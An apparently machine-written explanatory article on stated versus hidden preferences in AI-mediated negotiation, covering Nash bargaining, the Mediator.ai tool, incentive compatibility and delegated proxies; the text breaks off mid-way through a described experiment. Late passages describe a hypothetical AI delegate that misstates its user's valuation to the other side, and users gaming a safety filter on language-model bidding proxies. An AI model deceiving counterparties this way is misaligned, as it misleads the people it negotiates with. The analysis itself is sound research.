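# Stated and revealed preferences in AI-assisted negotiation, and whether interviewing users can surface hidden preferences

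## What it means for a preference to be stated, revealed or hidden

An AI system that negotiates for a person, or mediates between two people in a dispute, has to know what they want before it can tell a good offer from a bad one. The usual way to find out is to ask, through an interview, a questionnaire, a set of ratings or a written instruction. Researchers call this elicitation. Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues (2012) reported in *Negotiating Agents* that software could already reach better deals than people where it had a good model of the issues at stake, but that it fell short of the best available deal without enough knowledge of those issues and of the other side's preferences.

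Asking people what they want is not a reliable way to find out. People can say one thing and choose another, and in a negotiation they have good reasons to keep some of their preferences private. Economists and psychologists have studied the gap between what people say and what they choose for decades, and their terms and findings also apply to AI interviewers.

### Stated and revealed preferences

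A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what the person's choices imply they want. A job seeker who says a short commute matters most, but takes a better-paid job an hour away, has stated a preference for a short commute and revealed a preference for higher pay.

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time assumed that consumers maximise utility, a number that is higher for outcomes a person prefers, but nobody could measure utility with much certainty. Samuelson started from purchases instead. If a shopper buys a basket of goods x at prices p when another basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), the shopper has revealed a preference for x over y. To be consistent, the shopper must never buy y at other prices at which x is also affordable. From enough consistent purchases, an economist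 can begin to rank baskets without asking the shopper any questions.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and in later work, that a choice alone does not show the reason for it. In one of his examples, from 1993, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when two are left. Her behaviour fails the consistency test, since adding a second apple should not change her choice from nothing to an apple. She likes apples but does not like to take the last one. An observer who saw only the first choice would have recorded that she prefers no apple.

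*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a book chapter, extends Sen's argument to people with something to conceal. To say that behaviour "reveals" a preference presupposes an inner state for the behaviour to express. Whether the behaviour does express that state is an open, empirical question, because a person may act for covert, strategic ends and may even prefer to conceal their other preferences. This is common in bargaining, where a buyer who walks out of the showroom may want the car badly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also criticised the view, common among economists, that preferences are the ranking implicit in people's choices. He traces both this view and its main rival to interpretations that Sen had distinguished (Hausman, 2012).

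### Positions and interests

Writers on negotiation make a different distinction, between positions and interests. In their 1981 handbook *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury described a position as what a party demands and an interest as the need or concern behind the demand. In their best-known illustration, two men in a library quarrel over a window. One wants it open, the other wants it shut, and no partial opening satisfies both. The librarian asks each man why, and learns that one wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught. She opens a window in the next room, which lets in fresh air without a draught.

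*Six Guidelines for "Getting to Yes"*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, summarizes Fisher and Ury's advice to identify underlying interests instead of fighting over positions. A position is a preference stated to an opponent, so it is partly tactical. It also tends to specify one solution when several would do. Asking "why" worked for the librarian because each man knew his own reason and lost nothing by giving it. In other disputes, a party may not know its reason or may lose something by revealing it.

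### Four reasons a preference may be hidden

A hidden preference is one that affects what a person would accept but that they haven't stated. Jonker and colleagues use "hidden interests" in much the same sense, for things the parties might not mention but that still have an impact, such as time pressure on one side. A preference can be missing for four reasons, and a question that uncovers a preference missing for one reason may not uncover one missing for another. Suppose a woman negotiating a job contract has so far asked only for a higher salary.

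A user may have a preference she hasn't thought to mention. For example, she has to collect a child at five on Tuesdays, but it did not occur to her that this was relevant to a talk about pay. An open question ("what else would make this job hard to accept?") or a checklist of working conditions will usually bring it out. But an interviewer who has never thought about school hours will not ask about them, and a checklist long enough to cover everything would exhaust the user.

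She may also be withholding something, such as a willingness to accept ten per cent less than she has demanded. Jonker and colleagues explain that negotiators keep this quiet because an opponent who learns a party's reservation price, the least it would accept, can try to force exactly that outcome. Rewording the question does little to help, because she already understands it and knows the answer. Her reply can change depending on who will hear it and what they will do with it. Parties who trust each other enough may volunteer some information, and she might tell a confidential interviewer more than she would tell the employer, although she could still slant her answers if she thought they would affect the result.

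She may also not have noticed the preference herself. She thinks she turned down two earlier offers because of the pay, but both jobs would have put her in a noisy open-plan office. If someone asks why she refused, she will readily give an answer that may be wrong. Asking about particular occasions could help more than asking for reasons, because an interviewer can then see what the two jobs had in common. Giving her concrete options in which pay and noise vary separately could also help. With either method, the interviewer has to infer the cause, because she cannot recall it directly.

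Finally, she may not have formed a preference. She may never have considered, for example, whether she would give up a fifth of her salary for a four-day week. A question cannot retrieve a preference she has not yet formed, but a good one can describe the trade and give her time to work out what she thinks. Its wording and order may then help to produce her answer, which is why psychologists speak of constructed preferences. In *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, an MIT economics lecture, Schilbach (2020) discusses these last two problems, that people may lack access to what drives their choices and that their preferences may be malleable.

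### What people say they would pay, and what they pay

The gap between stated and revealed preferences is easiest to measure with prices, because both are amounts of money. Researchers ask people what they would pay for a product and compare the answers with what people pay when they actually have to. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias.

The comparison needs a real payment that gives people no reason to bluff. One common method is a lottery in which the participant states the highest price they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The participant must buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than their stated price, and otherwise there is no sale. Since the stated price never determines how much they pay, understating it can only make them miss a purchase they wanted, while overstating it can only make them buy at a price they didn't want to pay.

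*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 115 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments for the same goods, drawn from 77 studies. Hypothetical payments were 21% higher on average, though they were lower in 16 of the comparisons. The gap was larger for specialty goods, which buyers search hard for, than for everyday ones.

Other reviews found a larger bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covered 28 studies and 83 observations, including some on public goods such as environmental protection. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few studies found gaps of up to a factor of 25. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a 2019 review of 50 papers, found an average ratio of 3.2. These estimates are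 higher partly because Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios and dropped two extreme results, which reduces the effect of outliers. For ordinary purchases, an overstatement of a fifth to a third seems a more reasonable expectation than a doubling or tripling.

For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that a direct question about price overstates what people would really pay by 9%, and that a hypothetical choice task, in which people pick among products with different features and prices, overstates it by 19%. They suggest this may be due to coherent arbitrariness, in which a person makes the first choice in a series more or less at random and keeps later choices consistent with it, so the answers look stable without reflecting what the product is worth to them. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice formats, perhaps because these show people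 the alternatives. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Murphy and colleagues counted yes-or-no questions about a given price as choices, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted them as direct questions. Still, replacing direct questions with hypothetical choices may not bring an AI interviewer closer to what a user would really do.

Almost all of this evidence concerns buyers facing a fixed product, not people bargaining with each other. An exception, *From Hypothetical to Real* (2025), studied pawn-shop deals and found a persistent gap between the prices sellers named and those they accepted. The gap was smaller for things the sellers had bought or found than for personal possessions. The price a seller names may be an opening demand as well as a forecast of what they will accept, so tactics are hard to distinguish from honest misjudgement.

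### What people know about their own reasons

The payment studies show that people's statements about their preferences can be inaccurate, but not whether more careful introspection would have helped. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that often it would not. It proposes that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. Their explanations would then be right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

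Much of the evidence came from experiments that recorded both behaviour and self-report. In one, people afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to a heartbeat that stayed calm, which they believed was their own. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. However, they did not report being less afraid of snakes. In most experiments of this type that Nisbett and Wilson found, the treatment changed what people did but did not significantly change what they reported. Nisbett and Wilson asked the original investigators for the correlations between report and behaviour. Three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

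In another experiment in their review, participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and those who believed they had done so freely tended to move towards the view they had argued for. When the experimenters asked what their opinion had been a week earlier, people in the comparison group remembered correctly, but those who had shifted said they had always held their current view. An interviewer therefore needs a record of someone's opinion from before the interview to find out whether its questions changed their mind, because asking them afterwards won't reveal the change.

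Nisbett and Wilson have had many critics. Some reanalysed one of the supporting studies and found that its participants did have access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of Nisbett and Wilson's most famous example, in which shoppers choosing among identical stockings favoured the pair on the right but never gave its position as the reason. It argues that sceptics expect introspection to report on the wrong things. Even if the 1977 argument is right, it is about why people want things, and a person can be wrong about why she dislikes an office while still knowing that she dislikes it. An AI that interviews users is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer when it asks why they prefer an option than when it asks which option they prefer, but it has to ask why to find their interests.

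*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a Swedish experiment in which 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Counting every kind of detection, including what they said in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26%. They detected swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

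Participants who missed the swap explained the choice they had not made as fluently as a real one. Raters who did not know which explanations belonged to swapped faces found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn, so the original preference had not always vanished. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out politeness as the explanation. The same team later repeated the experiment with tastes and smells, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. The researchers call the effect choice blindness. Judging attractiveness at a glance is a low-stakes task, so the findings do not show that a tenant would miss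 a swapped lease. But a fluent, confident reason is weak evidence that the reason guided the choice.

### Why neither measure is the truth by default

Choices are evidence of what people want, but a choice reveals a preference only if the person knew what the options were, chose among them consistently and acted on what they wanted. People also choose by mistake, as when someone signs a contract without reading the notice period, or out of habit or under pressure. An employee who accepts the first offer because her rent is due has not revealed that she thinks it fair.

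Statements fail in other ways. A person may give a polite or tactical answer, or guess at what they would do in a situation they have never faced. But a statement can also give information that no single choice could, such as the reason for leaving the last apple. When what people say differs from what they choose, the difference is a reason to look into both, but it does not by itself measure the "real" preference.

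### Three standards for judging elicitation

An elicitation procedure therefore needs an external test. One such test is whether what the AI learned predicts the person's later choices, preferably ones with real stakes. This is the easiest test to apply, but it has every weakness of using choices as evidence of preferences. For example, a system would pass by correctly predicting that a smoker will buy another packet, even if the smoker wants to quit.

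Another standard is later satisfaction, meaning whether people are content with the agreement some time after making it. Asking them can identify deals they accepted and then regretted. But their answers are also self-reports, and their satisfaction depends on luck and the other party's conduct as well as on how well the AI understood them.

The remaining standard is what the person endorses on reflection, once they have seen the options, the consequences and the AI's account of their priorities. This is closest to Sen's own idea of rationality, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes as reasoned scrutiny. Choice blindness is a worry here. If people will defend choosing a face they rejected, they may also approve a summary of wishes they never had, so a click on "yes, that's me" is weak evidence. A stricter check would be to add to the summary one priority the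 user had plainly denied and see whether they object.

The standards can lead to different conclusions about the same interview. Suppose the job seeker tells an AI that she wants a four-day week, then accepts a full-time contract at higher pay. A year later she is happy with it, but on reflection she still thinks the shorter week would have been the better choice. Her answer to the AI did not predict her decision, but it matches what she still believes is best.

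## Mediator.ai: interviewing both sides and computing an agreement

Mediator.ai is a website that interviews the parties to a dispute separately and then drafts an agreement for them. Its maker announced it in April 2026 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of new technology terms, identifies him as Ian Clarke, who founded the peer-to-peer network Freenet. In *Show HN*, written under the username sanity, Clarke traced the idea to a prenuptial agreement that he and his then-fiancée had discussed with a local mediator eight years earlier. He found the meetings useful but saw no systematic way to turn them into a final agreement. When he looked for one, he came across a formula that the mathematician John Nash had published in 1950.

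### Nash's formula

The formula needs two things from each party. One is a utility function, a rule that assigns a utility to each possible agreement. The other is a disagreement point, the utility of what the party gets if the talks fail. Negotiators call a party's best option in that event its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A party's gain from a deal is its utility minus its disagreement point, and Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains:

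(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

The product is zero if either party gains nothing, and for a fixed total it is largest when the gains are equal. Nash derived it from four conditions, which *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) restates. No other deal may be better for both parties than the chosen one. Swapping the parties' labels must not change the choice, and neither must changing the units of either party's utility. The choice must also stay the same if options the formula would not have picked are removed.

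Suppose A hired B for a job that went badly, and a third party holds $1,000 that neither can touch until they agree how to divide it. If the talks fail, both get nothing, so both disagreement points are zero. If they are negotiating only over money and A gets x dollars, the product of their gains is x × (1,000 − x), which is largest when each gets $500.

But A also wants an apology. She would give up as much as $600 to have it, and B would find the embarrassment of apologizing as bad as losing $100. With the apology, A gains x + 600 and B gains 900 − x. These add up to $1,500, so the product is largest when each gains $750. A takes $150 and the apology, B keeps $850, and both are $250 better off than under the even split. Negotiation researchers call this a joint gain, value that both parties obtain by trading things they value differently. The mediator can find this deal only if it knows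 that A wants an apology.

### How the software gets its numbers

According to Clarke, hardly anyone used Nash's formula because even experts struggle to write down a utility function for a complicated deal. He gets around this by using large language models, which he found poor at estimating utilities directly but good at making comparisons.

A language model interviews one party about what she wants. She then invites the other party, who has his own private interview. The software generates draft agreements. The model compares them in pairs, using each party's interview to judge which draft that party would prefer. The software uses many such judgements to estimate each draft's utility to each party.

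A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, then looks for the draft with the highest Nash product. It scores a set of drafts, discards the weak ones and makes new drafts by altering and combining the rest, for example by joining one draft's apology clause to another's payment terms. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. The parties receive the highest-scoring draft and can still refuse it.

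Comparisons are an old idea in this field. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) distinguishes a value query, which asks for the utility of a particular deal, from a comparison query, which asks only which of two deals is better. It also points out that a mediator needs to learn only enough about the parties to find a deal that is close to Pareto-efficient. A deal is Pareto-efficient if it can't be improved for one side without making it worse for the other.

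Comparisons can nevertheless produce quite precise numbers when the deals include money. If A prefers an apology to $500 but prefers $700 to the apology, the apology is worth between $500 and $700 to her. A few more questions would narrow the range.

When the comparisons are noisy, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score s and assumes that X beats Y with probability e^(s_X) / (e^(s_X) + e^(s_Y)). If X wins three comparisons out of four, the scores differ by about 1.1. If X wins every time, the data fix the order but put no upper limit on the gap. *GENEGO*, a paper on a language-model negotiating agent, used this method to infer an opponent's priorities from the conversation. The agent recovered their exact order on 82% of turns and the top priority on 97%. That is encouraging for Clarke's approach, but the Nash product depends on how much each item is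 worth, and a mediator can't learn from a ranking whether an apology is worth $600 or $200.

In Mediator.ai, the language model makes the comparisons, so they are predictions from A's stated preferences rather than choices she made. She makes no choice until she sees the final draft. If the model estimates that the apology is worth $900 to her, the formula gives her the apology and no money, and she gains $600 instead of $750. If it estimates less than $100, the formula leaves out the apology, because its estimated value to her is less than its cost to B, and her gain falls back to $500.

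### The bakery

Mediator.ai's demonstration is a fictional dispute between Maya and Daniel, who share an apartment and own a bakery. They agreed to split the business equally. A year and a half later, Maya, who runs it, wants 70% of the equity. Daniel, who does the baking and has taken a second job that pays the rent, wants to keep his 50%.

An automated summary of the launch, also titled *Show HN*, gives the most detailed figures. Maya works 60 hours a week in the business and Daniel works 25, so her share of the hours is 71%, which is close to her demand. The draft agreement starts Maya at 62% of the equity and Daniel at 38%. Daniel can earn back one percentage point for every 200 hours he works, up to five points. The draft also records $4,800 in rent that Maya owes him, with a further two points of equity tied to its repayment within 24 months. Maya receives a management fee of $1,800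 a month before the two share any profit.

The fee gives Maya a larger share of the income than her 62% ownership would. If profits follow ownership, she gets $1,800 plus 62% of the remaining profit, which is more than 70% of the total in any month when the bakery makes less than $8,550. She gets roughly the income she asked for, while Daniel keeps more ownership than she wanted to give him. If she cares mainly about being paid for her hours and he cares mainly about being a real partner, both do better than under a plain compromise on equity.

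The version that commenters on Hacker News discussed had a 60/40 split, halfway between the two demands. One commenter sided with Daniel, arguing that the partners had already agreed on 50/50 and that Maya had gained ten points simply by demanding twenty. Clarke replied that the problem was presentation. In his view, the interesting terms were Daniel's path back to 50/50, Maya's salary, a mutual waiver of claims from the first 18 months, and a "shotgun" clause for ending the partnership, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. He then revised the example. In the automated summary's version, Daniel can no longer get back to 50%, because his 38% share can rise by only seven points, to 45%.

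Whether Daniel should accept either version depends on what happens without a deal. If he can enforce the 50/50 agreement, his disagreement point is high, and a good draft has to be better for him than that. If he can't, Nash's formula will give him less. Another commenter in sanity's thread, vintermann, objected that such a formula ignores power, and others answered that the disagreement points account for it. Both were right in a sense. Suppose that failed talks would cost A $200 in legal fees. With only money to divide, the formula would then give her $400 and B $600. It accounts for her weaker position by giving her less, which most people wouldn't call fair.

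A commenter also criticized the interview, saying the software should have asked Daniel how much rent he had paid before proposing a solution. His account of the dispute had apparently left this out. The automated summary does include a figure for the rent, so Clarke may have fixed this. But Maya and Daniel are scripted characters with no preferences beyond those their author gave them, so the example cannot show whether the interview would find a preference that a real user had left out.

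### The $50,000 apology

One commenter, Zababa, suggested that Clarke list the difference between stated and revealed preferences as a limitation of the product, because the product assumes that people want what they say they want. A professional mediator gave examples. In one, which the *Show HN* summary also mentions, a party dropped a $50,000 contract dispute after getting an apology, which was all they had really wanted. In another, a customer had paid for landscaping that the other side never finished. The quarrel turned out to be about the explanation for a romantic break-up, and it ended with a payment to replace the flowers.

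In the contract case, the claimant's position was a demand for money, but the underlying interest was an apology. A mediator who took the position at face value would have looked for a sum between zero and $50,000 and might have found one that both sides accepted, but the claimant would still have had no apology. The landscaping case is even harder, because no list of questions about a garden contract would include one about the end of a love affair. The customer might also have been too embarrassed to mention it, though people may be more or less frank with an AI interviewer than with a human one.

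The mediator also objected that software which proposes terms is closer to arbitration than to mediation, where the parties decide what is acceptable. The mediator estimated that mediation is about 90% soft skills. A party may value an apology less when it is in a draft contract because an algorithm calculated that it was worth including than when the other side offers it in person. Utility estimates made before the draft would miss this difference.

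Clarke replied that the interview is meant to bring out unstated preferences. The assistant raises aspects of the agreement that users might not raise themselves, and it uses several elicitation strategies to uncover the preferences behind a position. He added that there was plenty of room for refinement.

He gave no measurements of how well this works. Besides the bakery, he shared a draft Israeli-Palestinian agreement generated from positions that were a year old. He said that people going through a divorce had shown interest, but that he first wanted to be sure the product worked on less serious problems. The two examples show that the software can write a detailed agreement, but they don't show whether its interview finds what people leave out. A simple test would be to give role-players a secret instruction, such as "an apology matters more to you than most of the money, but mention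 it only if the conversation gets there", and count how often the interview reveals that preference.

Clarke's replies also concern people who have not thought to mention something. A user who deliberately withholds something needs a reason to disclose it.

### Whether honesty pays

In sanity's thread, the commenter watwut predicted that users would demand the maximum and pretend to care more than they do, so the more demanding person would win. Clarke, answering a similar question, conceded that a user could overstate her BATNA but warned that she would then risk losing a deal that benefited both sides. Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if nobody can do better by misreporting. Clarke claimed only that his product was "directionally so", not that it formally met this standard.

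The apology example can test this. B reports his $100 cost honestly throughout, and A decides what to tell the interviewer.

| What A tells the interviewer | Agreement | A's true gain | B's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an apology | A gets $500 | $500 | $500 |
| The apology is worth $600 (true) | A gets $150 and the apology | $750 | $750 |
| The apology is worth $200 | A gets $350 and the apology | $950 | $550 |
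| The apology is worth $50 | A gets $500 | $500 | $500 |

A gains more by mentioning the apology than by staying silent, but the formula doesn't reward honesty about how much it matters to her. If she says it is worth v dollars, she receives 450 − v/2 dollars in cash, and her true gain is 1,050 − v/2. Each dollar she takes off the true value therefore earns her 50 cents at B's expense, until v falls to $100. At that point the apology drops out of the deal and her gain falls from nearly $1,000 to $500. Clarke is right that a big enough lie backfires, but smaller lies leave A better off than telling the truth.

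B has little reason to reject the result. When A claims $200, B still gains $550, more than he would get without the apology, and he can't know that he would have gained $750 if A had been honest.

Lying can be risky for A because she does not know what an apology would cost B. Suppose she thinks there is a three-in-four chance that it would cost him $100 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost him $400. If she tells the truth, she gains $750 in the first case and $600 in the second. If she says $450, she gains $825 or $675, so this lie beats the truth in both cases. If she says $200, she gains $950 in the first case, but in the second the apology drops out and she gains only $500. On average, she gains $712.50 by telling the truth, $787.50 by saying $450 and $837.50 by saying $200. A selfish A would therefore say $200, and one time in four the two of them would lose an apology worth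 more to her than it would cost him.

B can also gain by lying. If A is honest and he says that apologising would cost him $400, she gets the apology but no money. She gains $600 and he gains $900. If he says $400 and she says the apology is worth only $200 to her, the software leaves it out because it appears to cost more than it is worth, and each gets $500. Each party gains by lying if the other is honest, but if both lie, they can lose the joint gain from the apology.

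Lying about the disagreement point works in much the same way. With only money to divide, if A falsely claims that she would get $400 without a deal, the formula gives her $700. Each dollar she invents brings her 50 cents, as long as the parties' claims total no more than $1,000. If both claim $600, the software will find no possible deal. In *Game Over*, the lawyer Horst Eidenmüller (2024) predicted something like this for AI-assisted negotiation in general. Once software can show the range of acceptable deals, a quick agreement in the middle may become normal, but sophisticated negotiators will shift the range in their favour.

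Lying is harder in the product than in the table. The interview is a conversation, so A has to give an impression instead of naming a figure, and she can't tell whether the model will take it as $200 or $50. Clarke also intends the product for people who suspect that a deal exists and don't want a long negotiation to find it, and such people may not want to take advantage of each other. But "an apology would be nice, but it's really about the money" is easy to say, and plenty of people would say it out of pride.

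### Why invariance to units does not prevent lies

Another commenter, eigenket, told watwut that Nash had already dealt with exaggeration by requiring that the units of utility not affect the result. If A multiplies all her utilities by k and adds m, her disagreement point changes in the same way, and her gain from every draft becomes k times as large. Every Nash product also becomes k times as large, so the same draft wins, and a user gains nothing by calling everything a million times more important than it is.

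But when A says that the apology is worth $200 instead of $600, her reported utility falls from x + 600 to x + 200 for drafts that include the apology and stays at x for drafts that don't. No single k and m can produce both results. Keeping the value of money the same requires k = 1, and m would then have to be −400 for drafts with the apology and 0 for drafts without it. A has changed how much money she would accept in place of an apology. Nash's formula uses that information to find joint gains, so it has to respond to the change.

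As eigenket noted, a user who gives one thing a heavy weight must give other things lighter ones. That limits the lie watwut expected, in which people pretend to care more about something than they do. But A lies by choosing those weights, and she profits by pretending to care less about the apology, which she wants most. The formula then treats her as less satisfied with the apology and gives her more cash to compensate.

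The economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian examined a simpler case in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979). Two people divide a single good, such as money, by reporting utility functions to a mediator who applies Nash's formula. The formula gives more to a party who values every extra dollar equally than to one who values each extra dollar less than the last. For example, if A and B are dividing $1,000, B's utility equals his dollars and A's equals the square root of hers, then the product √x × (1,000 − x), where x is A's share, is largest when A gets $333. If A claims that her utility also equals her dollars, she gets $500. Crawford and Varian showed that, among utility functions in which extra dollars never become more valuable, this straight-line report is each party's best choice whatever the other reports, so both make it and split the money equally.

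The lies waste no money here, because every dollar still goes to one of the parties. But each party now reports the same thing whatever its real preferences are, so the mediator learns nothing by asking. In the apology example, where the parties value several things differently, a mediator who learns nothing will miss the joint gain.

### Bargaining without utility numbers

Crawford and Varian's liar ranks outcomes truthfully, always preferring more money to less. She only misstates how quickly each extra dollar becomes less valuable to her. Her lie would therefore not affect a mediator who uses only rankings. Gupta and colleagues designed a method that uses only rankings, partly because people often know which outcome they prefer but can't give it a number, or don't want to reveal the number.

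They also worried about unintended distortions. A model that learns utilities from comparisons can get the order right but stretch or compress the scale unevenly, and Nash's solution is guaranteed to stay the same only under uniform changes to the scale. In their example, two parties choose a point between 0 and 1. The first prefers 0 and the second 1, and each party's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from its favourite point. With a disagreement penalty of 1 for each, Nash's solution is the midpoint. If the mediator squares the first party's dissatisfaction again, that party's ranking stays the same, but the solution moves to about 0.6, further from what it wants. A mediator that estimates utilities from a language model's comparisons, as Mediator.ai does, could make this error without anyone noticing.

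The alternative method revises the draft directly. The mediator first finds each party's favourite outcome. It then proposes small changes to the current draft and asks each party whether the new version is better, worse or the same. From the answers, it estimates the direction in which each party would most like to move the draft. It moves the draft in a combination of these directions, giving more weight to parties whose favourite outcomes are further from the draft, and repeats the process.

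Without the weights, two opposed parties would cancel each other out, and the draft would stay wherever the mediator started. With them, a draft at 0.2 moves towards the second party until it reaches the middle, because it starts 0.8 away from that party's favourite and only 0.2 from the first's. Gupta and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the parties' preferences, the method settles on a point where no small change would help everyone. They also proved that no method using only these directions can always find Nash's solution, so a mediator who works without utility numbers has to use a different definition of a good compromise.

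In a simulation with ten agents, Gupta and colleagues distorted the utilities of half of them without changing their rankings. Nash's solution shifted sharply in favour of the agents with distorted utilities, but the new method's did not. In another simulation, ten investors with different attitudes to risk chose a shared portfolio of up to 50 stocks by answering comparison questions. The more questions the mediator asked, up to 10,000 per investor at every step, the closer the result came to the one the method would reach with perfect information. No human would answer that many questions. A language model could answer them for the investor, but it would again be predicting the answers from an interview.

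The method also assumes that a draft can change gradually in any direction, which suits a stock portfolio better than a contract that either includes an apology or doesn't. It doesn't make people honest either. With two parties on a line, it settles halfway between their stated favourite points. If the first party's true favourite is 0.4 and the second's is 1, honest answers lead to 0.7. By claiming to prefer 0, the first party can get 0.5, which is much closer to 0.4. The method also wouldn't filter out A's lie about the apology, because the lie changes her ranking. She truly prefers the apology with $150 to a plain $500, but if the apology were worth only $200 to her, she would prefer the $500.

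### What no mediator can guarantee

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that there are limits to what any formula can do. They considered a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an item is worth to them. The ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure a sale makes sense. In this situation, no procedure can meet four conditions at once: honesty is each side's best policy, nobody expects to lose by taking part, no outsider puts in money, and the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

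An apology fits this description, with A as the buyer and B as the seller, if each can insist on the plain $500 split. Suppose that, as far as anyone else knows, its value to A and its cost to B could each be anything from zero to $800, with every amount equally likely. Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculations imply that the best honest procedure produces an apology only when it is worth at least $200 more to A than it costs B. In the running example the difference is $500, so the apology would go ahead. If it were worth $300 to her and cost him $200, there would be no apology. Under these assumptions honest procedures can capture about 84% of the possible gains, so mediation software can still be worthwhile, even though it has to give up some good deals to get honest answers.

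The limit is looser when a breakdown would cost both parties the whole $1,000, because they then have enough to lose that they will accept payments designed to keep them honest. Economists have devised schemes that charge each party for the likely effect of its statement on the other. Nash's formula includes no such charge, so A can lower her stated value at B's expense.

### Honesty with one's own AI proxy

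So far A has been trying to mislead a mediator who works for both sides. She might expect that she can tell the truth to an AI that works only for her. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (July 2026), Taksch Dube worked out when telling it the truth is wise.

In Dube's model, a person describes what she wants to a proxy, which is software that turns her description into an action such as a bid. She can get the proxy to take only those actions that some description would lead to. Dube defines within-range regret as the payoff of the best of these actions minus the payoff of the action that follows from an honest description. This regret equals the most she can gain by lying to her proxy, because choosing a description amounts to choosing one of these actions. So honesty is her best policy exactly when an honest description leads to the best of them. Dube calls a proxy loyal if it picks the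 best action available to it for its user.

Suppose she values an item at $200, and the only rival bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $300. Her proxy bids whatever value she reports. If the winner pays the losing bid, her best bid is $200, so she can report her true value. If the winner pays her own bid, reporting $200 wins two times in three but gains her nothing, since she pays exactly what the item is worth to her. Reporting $100 wins one time in three and gains her $100 when it does, for an average of about $33. A cleverer proxy would bid $100 when she reported $200, so she could tell it the truth.

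Safety limits on a proxy can restore the incentive to lie. Dube proved that honesty is no longer optimal if a limit stops an honest description from leading to the user's best available action but some other description still leads to it. For example, if the best bid is half the item's value but a rule caps bids at 40% of the reported value, the user can still get the best bid by overstating the value by a quarter. The user can stay honest if the proxy looks for the best action among the permitted ones, but benefits from exaggerating if a filter changes the proxy's choice afterwards and leaves the best action within reach.

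Dube tested this on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, and a filter unknown to the model then cut the portion of the bid above $40 by 60%. Seventeen models bid half the reported value every time, up to the $300 ceiling, which is the right bid without the filter. For a client who valued the item at $200, the filter reduced the resulting $100 bid to $64, and she could get back to $100 by reporting a value of about $380. Clients gained by exaggerating on all 25 models. The result shows that capable models bid predictably enough for users to exploit such a filter. Because Dube designed the filter for the experiment, the result doesn't show that commercial agents contain one or that users would discover it.

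The same reasoning applies to Mediator.ai. The language model that compares drafts on A's behalf is in effect her proxy, and it passes on her preferences as she described them. She gains $750 if she is honest and almost $1,000 with the best lie, so her within-range regret is nearly $250. The model represents her accurately, but it is not loyal in Dube's sense because accuracy does not serve her best under Nash's formula.

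A delegate is an AI agent that bargains for one user without asking for approval at each step, and it could be loyal to that user. A could tell hers that the apology is worth $600 to her, and it would tell the mediator or B's delegate that it is worth a little over $100. She would then have no reason to hide anything from her own interviewer, which helps elicitation. But B would face the same understatement as before, now from A's software. If his delegate overstated his cost in return, the two delegates could still fail to agree on the apology, even though both users had been honest with them.

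## Written instructions compared with observed choices

A user who is honest with her own AI agent still has to put her preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might book a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. An agent that had seen her earlier bookings could have guessed that she dislikes long layovers.

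Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University in Australia, ran an experiment to test whether an AI learns more about a person from a written instruction or from a record of past choices. They used lotteries because lotteries have few features and economists have studied for decades how people choose among them.

### The experiment

The results cover 267 American adults, recruited online between February and April 2026. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. In one of the harder pairs, the first lottery gave equal chances of winning $10.00, $5.25, $4.20 or $0.30, and the second gave equal chances of $6.75, $5.85, $3.00 or $2.70. The first pays $4.94 on average and the second $4.58, but the second never pays less than $2.70. The screen showed these averages and minimums, along with a few other statistics, so nobody had to calculate them.

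Participants then wrote an instruction in their own words for an AI agent that would choose for them in new, similar lotteries. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their 13 choices as they did. After that, they decided whether they would rather give an agent their instruction or their past choices.

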